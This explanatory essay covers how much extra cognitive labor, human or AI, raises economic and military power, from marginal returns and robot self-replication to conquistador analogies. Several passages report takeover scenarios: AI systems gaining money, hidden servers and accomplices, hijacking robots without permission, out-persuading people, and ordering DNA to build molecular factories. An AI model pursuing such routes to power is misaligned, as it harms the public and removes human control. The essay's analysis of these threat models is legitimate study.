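# Returns to cognitive labor in contests for economic and military power

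## What it means for thinking to pay

The returns to cognitive labor are what a person, a firm or a state gets from doing more thinking, such as more goods, more discoveries or a better chance of beating a rival. The dispute is about how large these returns are when the amount of thinking becomes very large, not whether they exist. Suppose one of two evenly matched countries gains a hundred times as many capable planners, engineers and analysts overnight, but no more factories, steel, electricity, soldiers, ships, laboratories or anything else. How much stronger is it after a month, a year and ten years?

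After a month the country still has the ships and factories it started with, but its new planners can schedule repairs better, find waste and choose targets more carefully. How much those gains are worth depends on how badly the country did these things before. After a year its engineers may have redesigned products and altered existing production lines, but a large plant begun on the first day is probably still under construction. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, the neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the labor economist Ioana Marinescu put the average time to complete a manufacturing project worth more than $100 million at 25.6 months. Ten years is enough to build what the engineers designed, learn from it and build again. It is therefore consistent to believe that extra thinking adds little in a month but a great deal in a decade.

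### Cognitive labor and physical inputs

Cognitive labor is the work of processing information, such as planning, analysing, designing and persuading, whether people or AI systems do it. Physical inputs are machines, buildings, materials, energy and manual work. Kording and Marinescu (2025) make a similar distinction in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They use "effector", a term from neuroscience and robotics, for anything physical that acts on the world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. More and bigger effectors change the world faster, while intelligence makes the same effectors less wasteful.

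Educated work falls on both sides of this line. Surgeons, trial lawyers and classroom teachers think hard for a living, yet Kording and Marinescu place their jobs on the physical side because the work has to be done in person. The other side is still large. Kording and Marinescu point out that 60 percent of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. That figure is a rough guide at best, since a job done from home may depend on someone else working at a machine.

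### Marginal returns, complements and substitutes

The marginal return to an input is the extra result from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought this idea into the debate about AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He gave the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. He proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, over what period, and which other inputs run short when intelligence is plentiful.

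Suppose an air force has 100 planes and 60 pilots, and each plane takes one pilot. Each new pilot up to the hundredth puts another plane in the air. The next few add something by relieving tired colleagues. The thousandth adds almost nothing, even if he flies as well as the first, because there is no plane for him. If the air force bought another thousand planes, his marginal return would recover at once. A low marginal return to thinking likewise reflects the thinkers' circumstances, and it can change when those circumstances do.

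Planes and pilots are complements because each is worth more when there are more of the other. Inputs are substitutes when one can stand in for the other. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. The elasticity is zero when inputs must be used in fixed proportions. If a cake takes two eggs, a cook with two eggs can make only one cake, however much flour there is. Two fuels that do the same job are at the other extreme, so the owner of a boiler that burns either oil or gas can do without oil entirely.

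Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere between the cake and the boiler. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, if the elasticity of substitution is below one, a fixed amount of one input caps output no matter how much of the other the producer adds. If the elasticity is one or more, there is no cap, although each further unit may still add less than the last.

The cap can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an AI developer with unlimited superintelligent researchers but only its present computer chips. With an elasticity a little below one, AI software progress speeds up to about thirty times its current pace and then levels off. That figure depends heavily on the assumed elasticity, but the case shows that gains can be very large even when researchers and chips are complements.

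Körding and Marinescu call the levelling-off "intelligence saturation" and illustrate it with a baseball batter. A better brain would help him predict where the ball is going, but some balls would still be out of reach or too fast to hit. Amodei accepts that such limits bind at first. He expects them to loosen as people and AI systems use intelligence to find ways round them, such as a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals, though certain physical laws would always remain limits. In terms of the elasticity, which Amodei does not use, thought and physical inputs would resemble the cake recipe in the first month and move some way towards the two fuels over ten years.

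In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones gave Amodei's phrase a form that researchers can measure. In his model, the return to smarter machines depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks slow down the rest. If the budget is fixed and machines become one percent better at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by one percent multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. With machines at a fifth of the budget, the gain is 0.2 percent. That share shrinks as the machines improve, because their tasks become cheaper, so each further improvement speeds up research less unless machines also take over new tasks.

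### More thinkers, faster thinkers, better thinkers

"A hundred times as much thinking" can mean a hundred times as many thinkers, the same thinkers working a hundred times as fast, or better thinkers. Writers on AI often treat the three as one, partly because the systems they imagine would have all three advantages. Amodei's definition of powerful AI covers millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

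Extra researchers speed up progress only as far as somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks, run them at once and combine the results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares a research team with a factory. A producer who doubles every input can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but two research teams that do the same work produce one discovery and a nearly worthless copy of it.

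Even then, some steps have to wait for others. Trammell imagines a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let more of them work in parallel. He also thinks AI researchers may be far easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies can start with identical knowledge and without years of training. He expects this to raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, perhaps by a lot, but not to remove it.

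Faster thinking shortens a sequence of steps, but only the part spent thinking. Suppose a weapon needs two years of development, half of it design and half waiting for parts and tests. Designers who work a hundred times as fast cut the year of design to less than four days, but the project still takes a little over a year. A hundred times as many designers at ordinary speed might save less time than that, if every design depends on the result of the test before it.

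Better thinkers may see things that more thinkers or faster ones would miss. Amodei observes that a tiny number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, make the most important discoveries in biology, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than random search. The inference is reasonable, but successful scientists also attract more money and better laboratories, which would produce much the same pattern. Variety among thinkers also matters. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein would have, because identical minds share their biases. Copies of one AI model have this weakness today, though he expects better training methods to reduce it eventually.

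Quality is also the hardest of the three to put into a formula, because we can count thinkers and time them, but "a hundred times better" has no agreed meaning. Jones multiplies the number of machines at a task by their productivity, so two ordinary machines count the same as one that is twice as good. This makes the model tractable, but it leaves out the problem of dividing the work, which worries Trammell.

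### Absolute and relative returns

The absolute return to thinking, discussed so far, is how much more a side can produce or discover. The relative return is the advantage it gives over a rival who is also thinking, and the two can differ widely. If both countries in the opening example receive the hundredfold increase, both may become much richer while neither becomes stronger relative to the other.

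The opposite case, in which a small improvement brings a large payoff, matters more for questions of power. If two equally good firms bid for a contract and engineers at one find a way to cut costs by one percent, that firm can bid just below its rival's cost and take the entire contract. A small gain can decide any contest in which whoever is ahead, however narrowly, takes the whole prize. But when luck plays a large part, a one-percent edge barely changes the odds. Theorists describe how relative strength affects those odds with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's probability of winning based on the strengths of both.

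Saturation therefore means something different in a contest. The limit on how many balls a batter can reach is a limit on absolute returns. A team whose batters are all at that limit gains nothing from further thought, but it still beats a team whose batters are not. Once both teams are at the limit, more thinking helps neither. Rivals also respond, as when a pitcher studies a batter, so a plan that worked last season may fail in this one. A team can then lose its relative advantage while keeping the absolute improvement behind it.

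Arguments about AI and power mostly concern relative returns. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should make of a new country of 50 million people who are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. That ratio measures the country's lead but doesn't determine its output. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky likewise rests his case on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans, and these resources include factories and machines.

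### Why AI raises the question

A population of human-level AI systems could do a great deal of cognitive work but would have few bodies and factories. Its owners could add AI systems about as fast as they could get chips, while mines, power stations and laboratories would grow at closer to their usual pace. The imaginary country with a hundredfold gain in planners is a simplified version of this situation.

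Estimates of how many AI workers could be deployed vary widely. Cold Takes calculated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal to about 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, gave a speculative figure of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million, and counted only tasks that AI systems could already do. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gave an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time. These figures measure capacity rather than usefulness, since a running agent cannot yet do every desk job. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reported that,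 by the company's own count, OpenAI researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026.

The imbalance in growth is easier to establish. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. US capital input grew 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, according to official figures cited by Kording and Marinescu.

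Amodei regards the lack of bodies as the best objection to the idea that such a population could dominate the world. He replies that AI systems could take control of existing robots and speed up the design of new ones, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. This reply depends first on whether a side with vastly more thinkers can use them to obtain the physical means it lacks, or whether materials, experiments and time would limit it, as most of the factors on Amodei's own list would suggest. The answer depends on how far thought can replace machines, materials and hands, and on how much output would rise if cognitive labor were free. Research raises the same problem, since a project such as the atomic bomb needed both ideas and enormous plants. A second question is how reliably the stronger side wins. Relevant evidence includes codebreaking and operational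 research (the scientific study of military operations) in the Second World War, German fighting skill against Allied material in both world wars, quantitative management in Vietnam, and the gaps between well-run and badly run firms. The last question is whether a lead shrinks or grows as its owner uses it, since a trader's advantage tends to shrink as he puts more money behind it, while in some markets the leading firm keeps pulling further ahead.

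## The case that more thinking becomes power

Those who expect the most from cognitive labor accept that a mind needs machines and materials to change anything, but they think a side with enough thinkers would soon get both. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is one of the fullest defences of this view, though its main subject is whether an AI system could use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described what such a system could do to the rest of the world in *Superintelligence* (2014). Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI systems no cleverer than people could do much the same through numbers alone. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, described how factories might multiply once AI did the thinking, which they called an "industrial explosion".

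Together these writers give an argument with three premises: humans dominate other species because they think better, thinkers can use thought to obtain physical means, and shortages of machines and materials limit a thinking population only for a while. If all three are true, a large enough lead in cognitive labor turns into a lead in everything else.

### Humans and other species

A chimpanzee is stronger than a person of the same size, but people decide how much forest chimpanzees keep. Yudkowsky looks for evidence of the returns to thinking in the energy our ancestors' brains used. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system, for example. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on slightly less energy, and more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favor using the saved energy elsewhere in the body, and brains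 would shrink. Instead, as hominid brains became more efficient, they also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that extra thinking remained worth the energy it used throughout that history. He admits that the fossils do not show how large the return was. Neanderthals may also have had bigger brains than ours, so he sees no sign of strong pressure for larger brains in the recent past.

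But putting people on the Moon took a large population whose members could talk, write and build on what earlier generations had worked out. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known advocate of the view that this accumulated culture, rather than individual cleverness, explains human success. If he is right, the great gain came from learning to pass on knowledge. People have already made that gain, so a mind cleverer than ours would not necessarily be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees.

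Yudkowsky replies that culture and intelligence depended on each other. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that people are near the limit of what sharing can achieve, because each person has to learn everything afresh, while AI systems could copy a skill outright. He cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. The crowd played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. The crowd would have pooled its efforts better if every member had had the best player's skill. Yudkowsky notes that the example is weakened by the fact that Kasparov was reading his opponents' discussions.

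Yudkowsky also raises the objection that the first crude sharing of knowledge may have been worth more than any later improvement could be. He answers it with the printing press, which only improved on writing but seems to have brought larger gains than writing did.

Henrich's objection therefore counts more against the idea of one brilliant machine than against the idea of millions of copies that share what they learn. It also matters for timing, because people with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before any of them farmed, and much of what they passed on came from trying things rather than from reasoning. The comparison between species is good evidence that thinking can eventually bring enormous power, but it is little help in estimating how much a side can gain in a year.

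### From thinking to physical means

Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", as summarised on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, includes AI research, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning and designing weapons. Making money is the most ordinary of these. Karnofsky imagines AI systems with the skills of well-paid scientists, software engineers and traders, which spend their income on hardware to run more copies until their "virtual economy" is at least as big as the human one. Each copy's income would probably fall as more copies sold the same services, and trading profits in particular shrink as more money goes into the same trades. Even so, the owner of such a large new workforce could buy machines, land and labor on the open market.

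Persuasion may get some of the same help more cheaply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did. The researchers then recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than that. In another study, the AI also raised more in real donations to charity than the canvassers did.

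Canvassers couldn't use their voices or facial expressions in typed conversation, and giving to charity is very different from renting out a warehouse to a stranger or disobeying an order. The study still shows that AI can outperform professional persuaders. AI can also hold as many conversations at once as its owner's chips can run.

Software already controls a lot of equipment, so AI systems could operate robots, vehicles and drones remotely, with or without the owners' permission. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete unaided has been doubling every few months, and that the newest models have exceeded the earlier trend (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

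Making better use of existing equipment does not require breaking into anything. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which leaves equipment idle for hours. This suggests that they are short of thinkers rather than equipment, and that researchers who never slept would speed up the work. But astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators. He says that doubling the speed at which astronomers think would just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Using idle equipment probably brings a large gain in some fields and almost none in others, and the gain comes only once.

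The most ambitious route is to design machines that build other machines. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI system works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that can deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to make molecular factories. He thought such factories would probably follow very soon if thought alone could solve the folding problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since solved much of it, and no molecular factories have followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he had in mind a superintelligence that would go straight on to the next step, and AlphaFold isn't one. But it shows that solving one hard problem by thought can leave much other work to do.

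Karnofsky writes about AI systems acting against everyone else, so they need human accomplices, disguised servers and property that nobody can shut down. A government or company that owned the same systems would start with bank accounts, factories and legal protection. Most of these routes would be easier for such an owner, and its harder problem would be quickly expanding what it already had.

### Robots that build robots

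Yudkowsky expects physical shortages to pass because, when one input holds everything else back, investors gain most by supplying more of it. Until now, he argues, building much faster robot arms has had little point, because the slow human brains directing the work would still have limited its speed. He concedes that new equipment takes longer to make than new code, so very fast thinkers might wait for it for what felt to them like ages, but he expects the delay to look short from outside. Amodei also thinks such limits will loosen, but he puts more weight on how restrictive they are at first.

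In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. A novice with a camera and an earpiece might do a skilled electrician's job under instruction, but the number of workers stays the same. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they need. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, which no industry can do today. Tiny machines would assemble products with every atom in its intended place.

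Growth could feed on itself from the second phase onwards. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for this feedback loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason may be Trammell's point that doubling every input is sure to double a factory's output, but not a research team's.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that if machines did all the work, physical output could double roughly every year, compared with every few decades at present. The estimate is based on the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. As a simplified example, suppose all the mines, plants and robots in an economy are worth 100 units, and every year they can produce another 70 units of mines, plants and robots beyond what they use up. If each new machine goes to work as soon as it is finished, the total doubles in about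 a year.

Construction time makes annual doubling much harder. Körding and Marinescu use a figure of 25.6 months for the average large manufacturing project. With a delay that long, 100 units of plant would have to produce enough each year to start about 300 more, rather than 70, for the total to double annually. AI and robots would therefore have to build far faster than people do, or build different things. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, a podcast about the input-output estimate, discusses the second possibility, that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. A shed that takes a month to build and lasts five years is a good investment if the economy will be 32 times larger by then. The podcast also argues that scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier.

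Present-day robot production is growing more slowly on average. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that it doubles about every three years across all types of robot. Humanoid production doubles every six months, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The main component bottleneck is the high-precision reducer, a gear unit that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement. Current supply would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, which manufacturers would reach in two and a half years if output kept doubling every six months. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond, much as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But all of this growth still depends on human workers and investors, so it is not evidence that robots can reproduce their own supply chain.

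Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for doubling times of a week. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a few days, which shows that physics allows such speeds. But duckweed needs only water, light and a few nutrients, and it makes nothing except more duckweed. Weekly doubling would depend on technology that nobody has built, whereas the case for annual doubling is based on measured flows between existing industries. Even annual doubling would greatly affect the balance of power if one country started years before its rivals.

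### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, tested part of this argument against historical cases. He was responding to the assumption that an AI system could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. His counterexamples were three small European forces of the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Within about two years he had taken Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months, although the Spanish needed decades to subdue the whole region. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from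 much richer states by 1513.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the "strategic and diplomatic cunning" that the Europeans had gained through practice. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for generations. Pizarro had talked to Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs.

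Disease is the most serious rival explanation, because smallpox and other Old World infections killed a huge part of the American population. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and was ruling through him before smallpox arrived, and the epidemic then killed his allies as well as his enemies. After reading a long history of both conquests, Kokotajlo judged in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that Cortés would have had more than a 10 percent chance of success without the disease, and possibly more than 50 percent. Even the upper end of that wide range leaves disease an important role. In Peru, an epidemic had helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited, so his conquest is poor evidence of what such a small force could do to a united and healthy empire.

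Local allies did most of the fighting. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many of whose peoples resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo includes such alliances in his explanation in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, where he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle, so that a force can start small. Cortés also defeated a Spanish expedition twice the size of his own, which had come to arrest him, and took the survivors into his army. But the native allies had their own reasons to fight, and Cortés would have found far fewer of them in an empire without resentful subjects.

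Equipment mattered too, though guns mattered less than people often assume. Kokotajlo ranks horses first, then steel armor and steel weapons. The Aztecs never fully learned to stop cavalry with pikes. Many Spaniards died despite their steel, and many others exchanged their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Ships may have been indispensable in two of the three campaigns. Cortés's men built a small fleet on the lake around Tenochtitlán, and Afonso had better ships than his opponents, though they had more cannon in several battles.

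Kokotajlo's evidence also has weaknesses. He scored his own predictions against a history written in the 1840s. One reader, drawing on more recent histories, objected that the Spanish toppled new and unpopular empires but did much worse against the fragmented Maya, and that the Portuguese held little beyond some ports and achieved almost nothing in China or Japan. Kokotajlo replied that full control can come later, because a people is conquered once it has lost its last realistic chance to expel the invader. That definition works fairly well for Mexico and Peru but hardly fits the Indian Ocean, where Afonso captured harbors without toppling the empires inland.

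The cases are mixed evidence about cognitive labor. The Aztecs and Incas had far more planners and commanders than the invaders, but they lost. The invaders' mental advantage was knowledge of earlier conquests and of how strangers had reacted to them, which is closer to better thinking than to more thinking. Apart from the ships on the lake, the invaders built very little, and they relied on armies, tribute and labor that other people had already organised. Their success supports the claim that a small side can gain physical means by taking control of other people's, but it isn't evidence of how fast anyone could build new ones.

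## The case that materials, experiments and time set the limit

Writers who expect less from extra thinking usually accept that AI will be clever. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman predicted in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that within a few decades AI would overtake people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as both normal and transformative. The economist Noah Smith went further in 2026, writing on his blog Noahpinion that machines smarter than people are already here and that daily life has hardly changed.

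These writers doubt that much more thinking brings much more control over events, for three reasons. Thinking needs physical things to act on. A given task has a best possible answer, and people may already be close to it. Some events are unpredictable, however able the forecaster. These reasons need different answers, because a factory short of machines can buy more, but no purchase can improve the play of someone who already makes the best move.

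### Thought needs things to act on

A country can have plenty of engineers and still be unable to make what it needs. Smith's example on Noahpinion is rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another in solution. Separating them cheaply depends on many small chemical tricks, which Chinese refiners have spent four decades building up. American and Japanese refiners cannot match them quickly, so China can cut off the rest of the world's supply.

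He gives a similar account of Zeiss, the German company whose mirrors go into the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high. The skill of making them is spread across many employees, who each know different techniques and don't always notice that they are using them. Nobody has written this knowledge down, so there is no blueprint for spies to steal. Without a refinery or glassworks to work in, even a million brilliant engineers would have little to learn from.

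Smith also explains how AI might weaken this barrier. A refiner could install sensors around its plant and give its workers recording glasses and gloves. AI could then use the data to suggest small changes, track which ones worked and suggest more. Lagging firms might catch up much faster, but only if they already had a plant. They would still have to test each change in a trial, and nobody knows how much of those four decades was spent thinking rather than running the next batch.

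Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how slowly people take up new technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides on the same argument, separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products that firms build on it and from the gradual spread of those products. A model can do well in tests even if no one has made a useful product from it. Narayanan and Kapoor later added, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

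One critic, oliviahelens, agrees in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the labor market will probably still be recognisable in 2035, but objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI a continuation of earlier technologies. Slow adoption across an economy is also a poor guide to a contest, because an army or a trading firm can gain an advantage by adopting a tool quickly while most of its country doesn't use it.

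### Decisions that are already nearly as good as possible

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Someone who always guesses heads will be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone who guesses at random. Working out that the coin favors heads therefore raises accuracy by ten percentage points, but further thought about the next toss won't raise it any more.

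François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks intelligence in general has a ceiling of this kind. In a post that Noahpinion quotes, he called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less once the ball is nearly a sphere. Smith treats this as a possibility. He says that Terence Tao, whom he considers the greatest living mathematician, seems superhuman at mathematics but gives ordinary advice about where to have lunch, perhaps because nobody could give much better advice about that.

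Smith also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI can leave people far behind in only a few real-world tasks, as it has in chess. In many others, they think trained people are already close to the "irreducible error", the mistakes that remain because events are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, particularly if those people work in teams and use simple automated tools.

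It is hard to know in advance which tasks are near their ceiling. At noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw with any opponent, however intelligent. Chess also has fixed rules, but the best human players turned out to be far from the ceiling. Barak and Edelman expected social manipulation to be more like noughts and crosses, since even a clever adult struggles to persuade a dog to give up a bone. The experiment with professional canvassers described earlier is evidence against this view, at least for typed conversations about attitudes and donations.

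There is also evidence that people can miss a good option for decades. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but as Amodei points out, they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Much of the delay seems to have occurred because nobody made the connection, although some of it may have occurred because they needed other tools and knowledge first.

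A ceiling applies to a given set of options and information, and thinking can enlarge both. CRISPR also gave biologists new options, and the person betting on the coin could film the toss and calculate how it will land. Smith suggests that some things that look random may follow patterns too complicated for people to grasp or explain to each other, which he calls "cloud laws". His main example is language, which AI learned to produce without the simple rules that researchers had spent decades looking for. He wonders whether economies or turbulent air might be similar, but offers no case in which AI has found such a law.

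A more certain gain comes from improving the many minor decisions. Even if people make their most important choices almost perfectly, most choices in a large organisation get only a few minutes' attention. A side with a hundred times as many competent planners could give a minor supply contract the care it now reserves for major ones. Each gain would be small, but there would be a great many.

AI software may also have a lot of room to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that software alone could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for how well programs use it) by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. The estimate does not account for human constraints, and progress could slow long before that point. A trillion times as much computation would greatly help with some problems, but it would not improve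 a guess about the bent coin.

### Forecasts that run out

Barak and Edelman expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. Their main argument is that a chief executive has to plan further ahead, and a longer plan depends on more events and more people, so small errors about these grow. Others can test an engineer's bridge design before anyone drives across the bridge, but nobody can judge a chief executive's strategy with confidence for years.

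Because errors in a weather forecast grow exponentially, even large improvements in measurement extend the forecast by only a few days. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that errors double every day and that a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches some limit L. If the error today is e, the forecast is useful for log₂(L/e) days, so each extra day requires measurements twice as accurate. If today's error is a thousandth of L, the forecast is useful for about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Instruments a thousand times more accurate add about ten more days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another ten.

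The country in the opening example has a hundred times as many thinkers. Even if it could turn that extra thought into a hundredfold gain in accuracy, it would forecast less than a week further ahead. In practice it would gain less, because accuracy also depends on instruments. Amodei makes the same point about the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract one another by gravity. He expects even incredibly powerful AI to predict this motion only slightly further ahead than today's computers.

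A few extra days of warning can still matter a great deal in a contest. An admiral who learns of a storm five days before the enemy does can move his ships in time. It is also uncertain how far the comparison applies to politics and business. Barak and Edelman say they are not claiming that either meets every formal requirement for chaos, and they don't measure how quickly errors in predicting a market or a war double.

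Barak and Edelman do offer some evidence from people, using Swedish army entrance tests to compare the cognitive scores of men in different occupations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent.

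The scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Company heads' scores rise with firm size, starting at about 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms with 10 to 24 employees. They also reflect whom boards choose, and boards may care more about experience or charm than about the quality of a candidate's plans. Barak and Edelman reply that firms that pay so much are unlikely to keep passing over better candidates. Even if they are right, the scores cover only the normal range of human ability, so we cannot infer from them what a far better strategist would achieve.

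One reader also pointed out that an AI system needs to find only one long-range strategy that people cannot match, so the argument would have to rule out every such strategy. Another disputed the division between short-term engineers and long-term leaders, because mathematicians can follow a program for many years before it produces a proof and many companies think mainly about the next quarter.

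A planner can also control something without predicting it far ahead. When someone balances a broomstick on their palm, errors grow exponentially, because the further the stick leans, the faster it falls. They cannot predict where it will be leaning in a minute, but they can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. Similarly, errors that double every day stay small if a planner corrects them every day. This favors fast thinkers, but they also need the means to make corrections. For example, a government that spots a shortage early still needs spare goods to send.

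Another response is to choose a plan that works fairly well in many possible futures. A farmer who cannot predict the rain can plant several crops, and an army can keep reserves. Such plans usually gain less than a correct guess would. Many are simple enough for people to find without help, so the cleverer side may have little advantage in choosing them.

Barak and Edelman see no insurmountable advantage for an AI system that makes its own long-term plans when it competes with people who have AI engineers and advisers of their own. Their argument is much less reassuring for a country whose rival has all the AI engineers. By their own account, AI helps most with engineering, and a side with far better weapons may not need a particularly subtle strategy.

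### Amodei's five limits

In a 2024 essay, Amodei takes a position between these writers and those who expect thinking to overcome everything. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that could limit its effects.

One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce. A lack of data may be another limit. Particle physicists already have many ingenious theories, but their accelerators produce too little evidence to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

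Amodei's other limits include intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems like the three-body system, and constraints from humans, meaning laws, habits and governments. He blames the human constraints for much of the delay in clinical trials and for some of the disappointing record of nuclear power and supersonic flight. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A ruthless government could ignore some of these constraints, for example by testing a drug on soldiers without their consent, so in a contest these limits may slow the more scrupulous side most.

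His last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. He expects only the other limits to loosen over time, for instance as people and AI improve clinical trials or create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy.

His best evidence comes from biology, where he used to work. He estimates that there is about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR, and that together these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. Many of them began as small projects or afterthoughts, and he thinks most did not depend on one another. He concludes that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. These are an insider's estimates rather than measurements, and hindsight makes any discovery look easier than it was.

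Some readers thought Amodei was still too cautious. One asked him online how he could be confident that there was no way round most of these limits, when AI would put far more thought into them than our whole civilization has given to any subject. Another expected humanlike robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei's framework cannot settle this disagreement because it identifies what might slow progress but leaves open how fast each limit gives way, and in what order, which he calls the key question.

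Amodei's view of AI's own progress has changed since 2024, when he thought AI would probably help to build better AI, but with less effect than people might imagine because of diminishing returns to intelligence. By January 2026 he thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. That September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), dated November, he calls for legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over that process completely.

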